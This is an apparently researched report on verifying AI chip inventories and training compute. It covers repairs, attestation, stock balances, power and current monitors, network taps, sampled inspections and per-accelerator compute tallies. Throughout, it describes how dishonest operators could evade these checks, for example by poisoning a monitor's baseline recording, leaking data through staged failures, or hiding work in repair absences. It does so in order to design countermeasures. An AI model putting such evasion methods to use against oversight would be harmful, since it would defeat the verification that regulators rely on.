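When a technician replaces a faulty power component on a GPU's board, the chip and its identity key stay the same, so the device should keep its record and its place in the stock count. It still needs a new attestation report before it rejoins the cluster, because the technician could have changed its firmware, and NVIDIA's attestation key changes when the firmware does.

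If a technician moves a GPU chip to a new board, the identity key moves with it but the board's serial number changes. A registry based on serial numbers would record one dead GPU and one new one for the same chip. The operator could then use the false loss to account for a different, working chip that it had hidden. The registry should identify each GPU by its chip's cryptographic identity and record the board's serial number as a detail that may change.

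Labels are also easy to move. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could move a chip's identifier to a different chip or present a correctly marked replica. They cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming identity with an attestation from the powered-on chip. This works for repaired devices but not for dead ones, which can't produce an attestation.

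### Seven healthy GPUs in a broken server

If the record has one entry per server, the verifier treats all eight GPUs as missing when operators remove an eight-GPU server because of one faulty GPU. With an entry for each GPU, the seven healthy ones can attest from the test bench while the server waits for a part.

This could greatly change the number of unobserved GPUs. In the 98,304-GPU example with three-day repairs, 240 servers with 1,920 GPUs are absent on average. If each server has only one faulty GPU and its other GPUs can attest, just 240 GPUs are unobserved, well below the 800 or so that could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year. But if half of the servers can't start at all, 1,080 GPUs are unobserved.

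NVIDIA's layout check for its protected server mode is designed for a complete server, so a server with only seven of its eight GPUs working would probably fail. The verifier would need a temporary policy that accepts seven GPUs and expires when the eighth returns. Valid reports from the seven wouldn't show that they were idle, so the verifier should also withhold their link keys until the server rejoins the job.

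An operator could instead move the seven GPUs into other servers. Each move would need a leave record at one machine and a join record at another, or the same GPU could appear in both policies. Because each GPU signs only with its own key, a fresh challenge to both machines at about the same time would expose the duplicate, unless someone had copied the key.

### Devices that can't sign, and devices that sign too late

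When a GPU is too broken to sign, its record depends on the operator, the repairer and the label on the board, and any of these could be wrong. The verifier should mark such a device "dead, identity unconfirmed" until someone physically matches it to its earlier record.

Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences to tell chips apart, as a possible means of identification, though their security and feasibility need more research. Versions that rely on electrical measurements would be of little use once a chip no longer powers on. A photograph of fine surface marks, taken when the chip enters service, might work better for such chips.

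The opposite problem arises when a device that the operator declared dead produces a valid signature. There are several possible explanations:

- A repairer brought the chip back to life and forgot to update the record.
- Someone exchanged the entries for two GPUs in the same server. In that case the other GPU should be dead, which the verifier can check.
- The operator made a false declaration and kept the chip.
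- Someone extracted the chip's private key and is signing with it elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls protection of this key the main security issue in remote location checks.

If a GPU recorded as absent, in repair or destroyed produces a signature, the verifier should record the signature and ask for the physical chip, rather than simply reject it as coming from a revoked device. If the GPU was recorded only as absent or in repair, a late correction to the record may be enough. If a witness signed a statement that the GPU was destroyed, either that statement is false or someone has copied the key, and the verifier should re-examine other destructions that the same witness confirmed.

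Checking for late signatures will catch only a careless prover, because a GPU running a secret job doesn't need to attest to anyone. Revoking its certificate would stop the owner from renting it to customers who check for revoked hardware, but the owner could still use it privately. The resale of "dead" chips is also a concern, because the owner of a smuggled chip presumably can't return it to the manufacturer for repair. An independent repairer would therefore have a use for donor parts and for chips that another operator wrote off too early.

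### Proof of retirement

Operators retire accelerators that break, but they also replace working ones with newer models. The working chips could still do a lot of computation, and an owner could store them rather than destroy them immediately.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require AI hardware to be off if existing methods couldn't show that it wasn't being used for prohibited purposes. Inspectors or other approved methods would continually verify that it was not running. The draft compares its verification with nuclear safeguards, which use more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A seal on a cabinet of retired GPUs would save the verifier from identifying every chip again at each audit, as long as the seal was intact and the original count was correct.

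For permanent retirement, the processor itself has to stop working. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways for an accelerator to disable itself if someone tampers with it. Large capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts, and it might be possible to add them to existing designs. Antifuses, which form a permanent connection when they receive a high voltage, could make the chip unusable, but they would have to be part of its original design. A more experimental method would burn critical components with nanothermite.

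The same mechanisms could in principle be used at the end of a chip's life. A working GPU would sign a final statement containing the verifier's nonce and then disable itself. The signature would identify the GPU but would not prove that it was successfully disabled, because the GPU signs beforehand. A GPU that has already failed can't sign the statement, so some physical inspection would still be necessary.

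Erasing a GPU's secret keys is not enough to retire it either. Without its identity key, the GPU may still be able to do arithmetic, but the verifier could no longer recognise it by its signature, which would be worse than leaving the key in place. Petrie and Aarne include deletion of data and keys among their tamper responses, but they do so to prevent theft.

### The annual stock balance

At each audit, the verifier can calculate how many devices there should be. If *B* is the opening stock, *A* the arrivals, *D* the departures that another custodian has signed for and *X* the devices whose destruction the verifier has confirmed, the expected stock is

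*E* = *B* + *A* − *D* − *X*.

If auditors find *F* devices, then *E* − *F* are unaccounted for.

The worked example takes its rate of permanent loss from a study, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Operators there physically replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs per year because of hardware and memory failures. In a stock of 100,000, that is 450 GPUs a year. All the other movements in the table are invented.

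| Entry | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| New replacements | +450 |
| Failed GPUs that the manufacturer has signed for | −300 |
| Failed GPUs with confirmed destruction | −140 |
| **Expected stock** | **100,010** |
| Valid attestations | 98,600 |
| GPUs that auditors have found switched off and identified | 1,100 |
| GPUs that repairers confirm they are holding | 290 |
| **Total found** | **99,990** |
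| **Unaccounted for** | **20** |

The expected stock is slightly above 100,000 because it includes ten failed GPUs awaiting destruction. If the operator had removed them from its books when they failed, the balance would not have shown them.

Accounting for chips should be more exact than accounting for plutonium because chips are separate objects with unique identities. Auditors therefore don't face the measurement problem that arose at Tokai. A discrepancy of 20 GPUs means that devices are missing or the records contain errors, and the verifier can find out which identities are involved.

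The verifier should compare lists of GPU identities as well as totals. If 60 recorded GPUs were missing and auditors found 40 that were not in the records, the totals would differ by only 20. All the counts have to refer to the same moment, so that an operator can't move GPUs between buildings and have auditors count them twice.

At 40% of peak speed, 20 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, which is only 2.5% of 10²⁵. False losses are a larger risk because they accumulate. If an operator falsely declared 450 working H100s dead each year, spread evenly over the year, the diverted chips could together perform 10²⁵ operations in a little under two years. Temporary absences don't build up this way if repairs keep pace with failures.

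### How uncertain the loss rate is

The 0.45% rate comes from only about five replacements per year. If it is based on a single year of observation, random variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15% to 1.1%, or 150 to 1,100 GPUs in a stock of 100,000. The rate also counts all replacements, and some of the replaced GPUs may have gone back into use after repair.

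Large training clusters could have much higher losses. Meta's Llama 3 run had 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory in 54 days. If each had led to a replacement, the annual rate would have been about 9%, or 9,100 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000. This is probably too high, because a reset or restart would have been enough in many cases. But if a verifier accepted that rate as normal, a dishonest operator could divert working H100s at a steady 9,100 a year, and the diverted chips could reach a total of 10²⁵ operations about five months after the diversion began.

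A benchmark loss rate is therefore too uncertain to replace evidence about individual devices. With 450 genuine losses a year, a verifier would need to check fewer than two dead GPUs a day on average. With 9,100, it would need to check about 25 a day, which would still be manageable if the devices went to a few elimination facilities.

### Checking the opening stock

A balance can be correct every year and still omit chips that the operator never declared. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes first locating chips, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report their production and sales to an international registry, which it compares with International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs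 and shipping papers, and large users' purchase and deployment data in regular and surprise audits.

The registry could also compare different owners' records. When an operator returns 300 GPUs to a manufacturer, 300 arrivals with the same identities should appear in the manufacturer's stock. If the manufacturer repairs some and sells them, they should appear in the new owners' stocks under their original identities. Across all owners, the number of chips produced must equal the number still in stock plus the number destroyed. These checks would make it harder to hide an existing chip, because the false entry would have to agree with another party's records, but they would not reveal a chip that a factory had made secretly.

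### Fleet software and the Chip Security Act

Commercial systems track location and working condition more thoroughly than they track repairs and retirement. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software was opt-in when announced in December 2025. The 2026 general release of Fleet Intelligence also has an inventory of GPUs across data centres and clouds.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced it would make the previously optional software mandatory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPU computing) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as Meta used in its largest test. NVIDIA also plans physical checks after shipment, but hasn't disclosed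 any penalties for customers who don't comply.

Because the software runs on the server, it can't report on a GPU that is on a repair bench or in a shipping box. Avellar and Grunewald point out a similar weakness in location checks that use network delays, which can't begin until a chip is installed and online.

US law may soon require tracking for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries of concern. The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

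*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" are only one of several options. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move hardware before the auditors arrive. If auditors were checking a stock balance, predictable dates would also give an operator time to borrow GPUs or complete missing records.

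Existing export records wouldn't be enough for the balance either. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the US export-control agency's data shows total shipments rather than what is currently at a site. The agency's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although data centres in a special authorisation programme must keep them and report twice a year.

They propose a central registry from which officials could choose chips at random and require their owners to send them to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Unlike remote attestation, this would work for a dead chip. But the registry would have to record repairs promptly, or an honest owner could be asked for a GPU that was already at the manufacturer. Staff would also have to examine a dead chip for signs of relabelling, since it couldn't confirm its identity by signing.

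### Sealed enclosures with spare GPUs

Some of these records would be unnecessary if broken accelerators never left their enclosures. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that cannot be opened once closed. An enclosure with more accelerators is more likely to have one fail, so they suggest including spares. Solid-state drives similarly include spare memory to replace memory that wears out.

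This design suits some networks better than others. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, the GPUs connect through central switches, so the other GPUs can keep running when one fails. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, where one failed chip makes routing data more complicated.

The number of spares needed depends on the rate of permanent failures, which is uncertain. Suppose a sealed rack has 72 GPUs and should last four years without repair. If 0.45% fail permanently each year and failures are independent, four spares would be enough for about 99% of racks. That would leave 68 GPUs for the job, so the rack would need about 6% more GPUs than it used. At a 9% annual failure rate, it would need about 31 spares, or 76% more GPUs. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers might tolerate cost increases of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

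Parts other than accelerators also fail. At IBM's monthly failure rate for servers, a rack with as many GPUs as nine ordinary servers would have two to five hardware failures a year. It would make sense to leave power supplies, fans and storage drives outside the seal, so that technicians could replace them without access to the accelerators.

Spare GPUs would need their own records. An operator could use healthy spares for hidden work, so the enclosure's guarantee processor should keep them disconnected until another GPU fails. It should then disconnect the failed GPU permanently, even if it later starts working again.

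With 72 GPUs per enclosure, an auditor responsible for 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,390 seals to examine. Petrie and Aarne warn that a larger enclosure has more surface to attack and that an attacker who opened it would gain access to many GPUs at once. They suggest that accelerators send frequent "all OK" signals, so that someone can investigate when the signals stop. But a sealed rack may also stop signalling because of an ordinary power or network fault. If technicians have to break the seal to repair it, the verifier must identify all 72 GPUs again before the rack is resealed.

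## Checking whether an absent accelerator is really out of use

Most entries in an absent GPU's repair record come from the operator. To check them, the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the GPU itself, such as measurements of its power draw, the traffic on its network link or an inspector's visit. Most of this evidence is easier to interpret when the GPU is supposed to be completely off.

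### Off is easier to check than idle

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data centre could unplug some chips or servers while the rest keep running, and that cameras or physical inspections could confirm this. If every absent server had to be unplugged, a failed server would draw no current and would soon cool to room temperature. Any current in its cable would break the rule, regardless of what the server was doing.

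But some absent servers need power, because technicians are testing them or expect them back within minutes. The verifier then has to know how much a GPU in such a server could compute without drawing enough power to raise suspicion. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on this amount and estimates it from measurements on NVIDIA A100s.

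This is difficult because the energy an operation uses varies widely. Across 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Idle power also varies. In 25 readings, the A100's idle power ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy use. A 5% allowance for meter error widens the range to 41.2 watts.

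An idle GPU has no declared work to run cheaply, so only the range in idle power can hide anything. The cheapest hidden operation cost at least 0.51 picojoules, and an A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion operations per second. Setting declared work to zero in Kimpson and colleagues' formula gives a hidden share of

41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26,

or 26% of the GPU's capacity. That cheapest operation multiplies zeros, which is useless. Running part of a real language model cost at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, which lowers the limit to 5%.

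| What the absent GPU is supposed to be doing | Most hidden work the meter can't rule out (share of 16-bit capacity) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and unplugged | Practically none |
| Nothing, but switched on; hidden work resembles a real model | 5% |
| Nothing, but switched on; hidden work is as cheap as possible | 26% |
| Small declared jobs that the verifier can re-run | 34% |
| Small declared jobs; the verifier checks only the number format | 116% |

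The last figure exceeds 100% because hidden 8-bit operations can run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. It is a worst case that a real schedule may not reach. On a second A100, however, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work, and hid up to 41% of the GPU's capacity. The 34% figure also holds only if the verifier knows the GPU's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish.

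A power meter therefore gives weak evidence about a server that runs small jobs outside the main job, as some did in the South Korean cluster, but fairly good evidence about an idle one. If H100s behaved like A100s, 1,920 apparently idle GPUs doing 5% hidden work could match about 250 GPUs training at 40% of peak speed. That is well below the roughly 800 needed to reach 10²⁵ operations in a year.

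These limits are for a single GPU with its own meter. One meter for the whole building would be almost useless, since 1,920 GPUs are only 2% of the cluster and changing the data values alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. The study used the GPU's built-in energy counter, which a verifier couldn't trust. An external meter would include cooling and power-conversion losses, which would widen the range. The study also didn't include failed GPUs. A failed GPU might draw less power than a healthy idle one, or more if it has a short circuit or a hung program.

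### Recognising idle from the shape of the current

Total energy doesn't show how the current changes from moment to moment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of training, text generation, idling and other activities. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, which were idling and two stages of running a language model. The statistical model scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from those activities, and an alarm began when three of five consecutive stretches scored too high.

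On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among periods of text generation. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. That alarm came during idling, which made up 8.35 of those hours.

An absent GPU should be simpler to check because it is only permitted to idle, though Kimpson didn't test a model fitted to idling alone. False alarms would be a problem at scale, since a very rough rate of one per GPU every 8.35 hours would mean about 230 an hour across 1,920 idle GPUs. The verifier could ignore brief alarms, since a hidden job that ran for only a few seconds at a time would achieve little. Idling also varied from day to day, and the monitor flagged 9% of it on one day and 0.1% on another.

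A more serious weakness is that the monitor relies on a recording of permitted activity. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed every stretch of the hidden run that most resembled permitted work. There were no extra false alarms to reveal the problem. Testing the monitor with known training wouldn't have revealed it either, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training. An inspector should therefore witness the recording, and later tests should use work that is hard to distinguish from idling.

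An alarm also shows only that the activity was not on the permitted list. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI computing, so a technician's stress test would probably set it off. The operator would have to declare such tests in advance.

### Network taps and hashed traffic

A network tap copies the data on a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world without showing it to the verifier:

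1. The gateway overwrites packet fields that could carry hidden messages and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and verifier generate them jointly.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is getting out.
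4. The operator keeps the original traffic. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that checks it.

If each server had its own tap, a dead server's tap would produce no hashes, because the server would send no packets. A single hash after the reported time of failure would contradict the operator's report, and the verifier wouldn't need to know what was in the packet.

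The absence of hashes is weaker evidence that an accelerator is out of use, because a pulled cable stops them just as a dead server does. A group of diverted GPUs could also exchange data over links that have no taps. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of the data centre don't directly prevent hidden work, only the removal of its results. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests placing the taps around as few as several hundred accelerators when they only run finished models. For training, the taps may have to surround the whole cluster, unless they can cope with the much faster links between GPUs, which engineers are still testing.

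The gateway paper also considers false breakdowns as a way to leak data. An operator could interrupt a response at a chosen point and blame a hardware failure, using the choice of point to send a short message to someone outside. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If each could carry 13 bits, the total would be about one kilobit a day, and leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years. Messages hidden in the model's ordinary output are a much bigger problem, because they could carry about 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to leak the same model in under three days.

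Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the traffic for suspicious failure rates. Like limits on absences, this requires a reliable baseline. The gateway also needs testing in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second.

An operator could get around the taps by storing the results of hidden work on the drives of servers sent out for repair. The drives should therefore stay behind, or the verifier should confirm that they are empty.

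### Filling the memory of a working GPU

Some absent GPUs still work, such as the seven healthy ones in a server with one fault. Cankaya describes a way to keep them from holding a model. The verifier fills all their memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a strict time limit. An operator that has replaced some of the data with a model has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000.

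Filling the memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. That is too slow for a ten-minute restart but reasonable for a three-day repair. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's. Until someone demonstrates this, it would be safer to disconnect the server from the others during the test so that it cannot get outside help.

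### Inspecting a random sample

In Shavit's scheme, an inspector first confirms that the chip's serial number matches the one requested, then reads its logs and looks for signs of tampering. For an absent GPU, the inspector would also check that it is where the records place it, note which cables are connected, and try to start it. Failure to start is good evidence of a breakdown, but a GPU that starts normally may still be faulty, because some faults are intermittent.

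The verifier doesn't have to inspect every absent GPU. Suppose *A* are absent, the operator has diverted *d* of them, and the inspector chooses *s* at random. There are C(*A*, *s*) possible samples, of which C(*A* − *d*, *s*) contain no diverted GPU. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

*P* = 1 − C(*A* − *d*, *s*) / C(*A*, *s*).

With 2,000 GPUs absent, 200 diverted and 30 inspected, the chance is about 96%. It falls quickly when the operator diverts fewer:

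| GPUs diverted, out of 2,000 absent | Chance of finding one in 30 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96% | 29 |
| 100 | 79% | 58 |
| 50 | 53% | 115 |
| 20 | 26% | 277 |
| 8 | 11% | 624 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1,900 |

Small diversions also do less harm, since 200 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁵ operations. And an operator who keeps GPUs diverted for months has to escape every inspection. If the verifier draws a new sample of 30 each week, the chance of finding at least one of 20 diverted GPUs within 13 weeks is about 98%. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so weekly samples of 30 would take two inspectors.

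Knowing which GPUs are absent greatly reduces the number of inspections needed. If the inspector instead chose from all 98,304 GPUs in the cluster, 30 inspections would have only a 6% chance of including at least one of the 200, and the inspector would need about 1,460 inspections for a 95% chance. The inspector still needs to inspect some GPUs that attest normally, because the operator may have tampered with them.

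The sampling unit should match the unit the operator diverts. If the operator diverts whole servers, 200 diverted GPUs are 25 servers out of 250. An inspector who visited 30 servers would then have a 97% chance of finding at least one diverted server, even though the inspector would see 240 GPUs.

### Getting there before the operator puts it back

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every diverted GPU in the sample, which requires reaching each one before the operator can return it. If the operator returns four out of five in time, the chance of finding at least one, with 200 diverted and 30 inspected, drops from 96% to about 45%.

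A GPU that never left its rack is the hardest to check, because the operator can stop the hidden job in seconds. The inspector would find an idle GPU and a plausible repair ticket. Inspection therefore works best alongside a power or traffic record that covers the days before the visit. The verifier should also finalize the list of absent GPUs before drawing the sample, and still inspect any that "recover" after the draw. The random numbers for the draw could come from the same kind of joint procedure as in the gateway, so that neither side can influence which GPUs are chosen.

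GPUs that have left the site may be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. All 1,920 absent GPUs from the example would use only about 2 megawatts in another building.

### Secret buildings and confidential data

Operators have good reasons to resist these checks. Inspectors could learn about the layout and security of a secret facility, and sensors could reveal what its computers are doing. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a GPU's magnetic emissions were enough to work out the design of the model it was running.

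To address concerns about access, Shavit suggests that operators could remove any storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site. This keeps inspectors out of the building, but the operator could use the time spent on packing and transport to retrieve a diverted chip. As a compromise, the operator could hand over the server at the gate within an hour or two. For inspections that must happen inside, Cankaya suggests teams from different backgrounds who monitor one another.

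To protect confidential data, Cankaya would let only hashes and agreed results leave the facility, and the operator could check every message. A malicious device belonging to the verifier could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused an error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate. Cankaya expects operators to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

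Secrecy and cost are smaller problems for absent GPUs than for working ones, because an unplugged server has no workload to reveal and few servers are absent at any time. The operator could move every server that has been absent for more than a day to a separate repair room with its own power meters and network taps. Inspectors would need access to that room but not to the main halls. They could count all the servers in it every day, so they would notice a missing one without any sampling.

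The operator could still fill the room with dummy servers, so inspectors would have to open a random sample and check the chips' identities. It could also use absences shorter than a day, which at the higher failure rate would let it run up to about 640 GPUs in secret at any time.

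## Bounding a run's total compute when membership changes

Some absences will always remain unexplained, so a verifier also needs to know how much computation they could add to a training run. A rule on a model's total training compute requires one figure for the whole run, even though the list of GPUs may change 160 times a day. The membership record gives a rough upper bound. Each accelerator could keep its own tally to allow a closer count, but so far this seems to exist only as a proposal.

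### Adding up the epochs

In epoch *k*, let *m(k)* be the number of members that attest, *a(k)* the number absent and *t(k)* the length of the epoch in seconds. If no GPU can perform more than *p* operations per second, the run's total compute *C* satisfies

*C* ≤ Σ *m(k)* × *p* × *t(k)* + Σ *a(k)* × *p* × *t(k)*.

The second sum treats every absent GPU as if it had worked on the run at full speed.

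Suppose a cluster has 100,000 H100s and trains for 100 days, with 98,000 GPUs attesting at any time and 2,000 absent. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the attesting GPUs can perform at most 5.2 × 10²² operations in an average nine-minute epoch, and the absent ones 1.1 × 10²¹. Over 16,000 epochs, these limits add up to 8.4 × 10²⁶ operations for the attesting GPUs and 1.7 × 10²⁵ for the absent ones, or about 8.5 × 10²⁶ in total.

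The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. They include almost the same method, except that a company also multiplies by its average utilisation.

The guidelines use an average peak speed for clusters with several types of chip. A verifier should instead use each device's own peak speed, because newer and faster chips may replace failed ones. A valid attestation report already identifies the hardware model.

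If the declared total is always 100,000, the upper bound is the same however many GPUs are absent. Absences affect the result only when the verifier knows more about the attesting GPUs than their peak speed.

### Utilisation and number format matter more than a 2% absence

GPUs in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilisation, the example run would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission uses 50% in its worked examples, which would give 4.3 × 10²⁶.

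The number format can make a bigger difference. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so the 16-bit peak is an upper bound only if the verifier can rule out 8-bit work.

| Assumption | Whole cluster, 100 days | 2,000 absent GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, full speed | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit, full speed | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
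| 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% adds 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times as many as the absent GPUs could perform in 16-bit at full speed. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit at 40% utilisation adds 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the absent GPUs' 16-bit maximum.

A false description of the workload could cause an even larger error. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 20% of a data centre for training and 80% for running finished models, but uses all of it for one training run. On the example cluster, the developer would report 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.4 × 10²⁶.

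The verifier can check the hardware estimate against the model itself. For many large language models that use all their parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission gives the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 57 trillion tokens would need about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which matches 40% utilisation. If the operator reported only 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the operator would have to explain why its GPUs were so inefficient or what else they were doing.

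Absent GPUs can create more uncertainty than utilisation does in three situations, one of which is when many GPUs are missing. If the verifier knows only that utilisation is between 40% and 50%, absent GPUs could add more uncertainty than that range does once they make up over a sixth of the cluster. The 18% upper limit given earlier for rack-scale repairs exceeds this threshold.

Absences also matter when the verifier can measure the attesting GPUs accurately. If 2% of the GPUs are absent and all run at equal utilisation, absences matter more than measurement error once that error falls below about 2%. If the absent GPUs could be running at full speed while the others average 40%, the threshold is about 5%.

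The last case is a rule that forbids a separate hidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls one approach "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, and the verifier checks it. The operator must show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The example cluster has 240 million GPU-hours in 100 days. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation needs 7.0 million of them, or 2.9%. The absent GPUs' 4.8 million hours are already unverified, so the verifier could leave no more than about 2.2 million of the attesting GPUs' hours unexplained.

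### A tally on every accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose a more precise count that uses their guarantee processors, the trusted chips that control all data entering and leaving an accelerator. Each processor would track its accelerator's operations with hardware counters, by examining the code it runs or by estimating from its power use. The scheme has four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again before the job, which erases any stored data.
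2. The guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its full table of session counts.
4. The recipient's guarantee processor adds any sessions that are new to its own table. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The counts in a device's table add up to the number of operations that could have influenced the data on that device. Some counts may be out of date, but only because other devices have since done work whose results haven't reached this one.

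In the following example, devices A, B and C start with sessions A1, B1 and C1. B fails and later returns with a new session, B2. Counts are in arbitrary units.

| Event | A's table | B's table | C's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 100 units of work and sends the result to B | A1 = 100 | A1 = 100, B1 = 0 | C1 = 0 |
| B does 50 units and sends the result to C | A1 = 100 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 0 |
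| B does 20 more units, then fails | A1 = 100 | Erased | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 0 |
| C does 40 units and sends the result to A | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40 | Erased | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40 |
| B restarts and copies the training state from A | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40, B2 = 0 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40 |
| B does 30 units and sends the result to C | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40, B2 = 30 | A1 = 100, B1 = 50, C1 = 40, B2 = 30 |

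C's table adds up to 220 units, but the three devices have done 240. The missing 20 are the units that B did just before it failed, which were lost because B never sent anything that depended on them. B's first 50 units are still in the tables of A and C, and B gets that entry back when it copies the training state.

Keeping separate entries and taking the higher count prevents double counting. If each device kept only a running total and added whatever total it received, A would send 100 to B, B would send 150 to C, and C would send 190 back to A. A would then add 190 to its own 100 and get 290, which counts its first 100 units twice. In a training job, where devices exchange data at every step, two devices with equal totals would double them with each exchange. Taking the higher count also prevents a delayed message with an old count from reducing a newer one.

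B needs a new session number when it returns because its count starts again from zero. If it kept using B1, it would report 30 after its last piece of work. C would keep the higher count of 50, and the 30 units would not be counted. An operator that could make a device reuse its session number could therefore hide work after every restart. The guarantee processor has to create the number itself, and the join record for each epoch should include it so that the verifier can spot a repeat.

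An accelerator may keep working while it sends a long message, and the later work could affect the end of the message. The guarantee processor therefore adds an allowance to its count in advance and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. The allowance causes a small error that doesn't grow, because recipients keep the highest count rather than adding the counts together.

### Restarts make the tables longer

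Petrie and Aarne estimate that a table with a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count.

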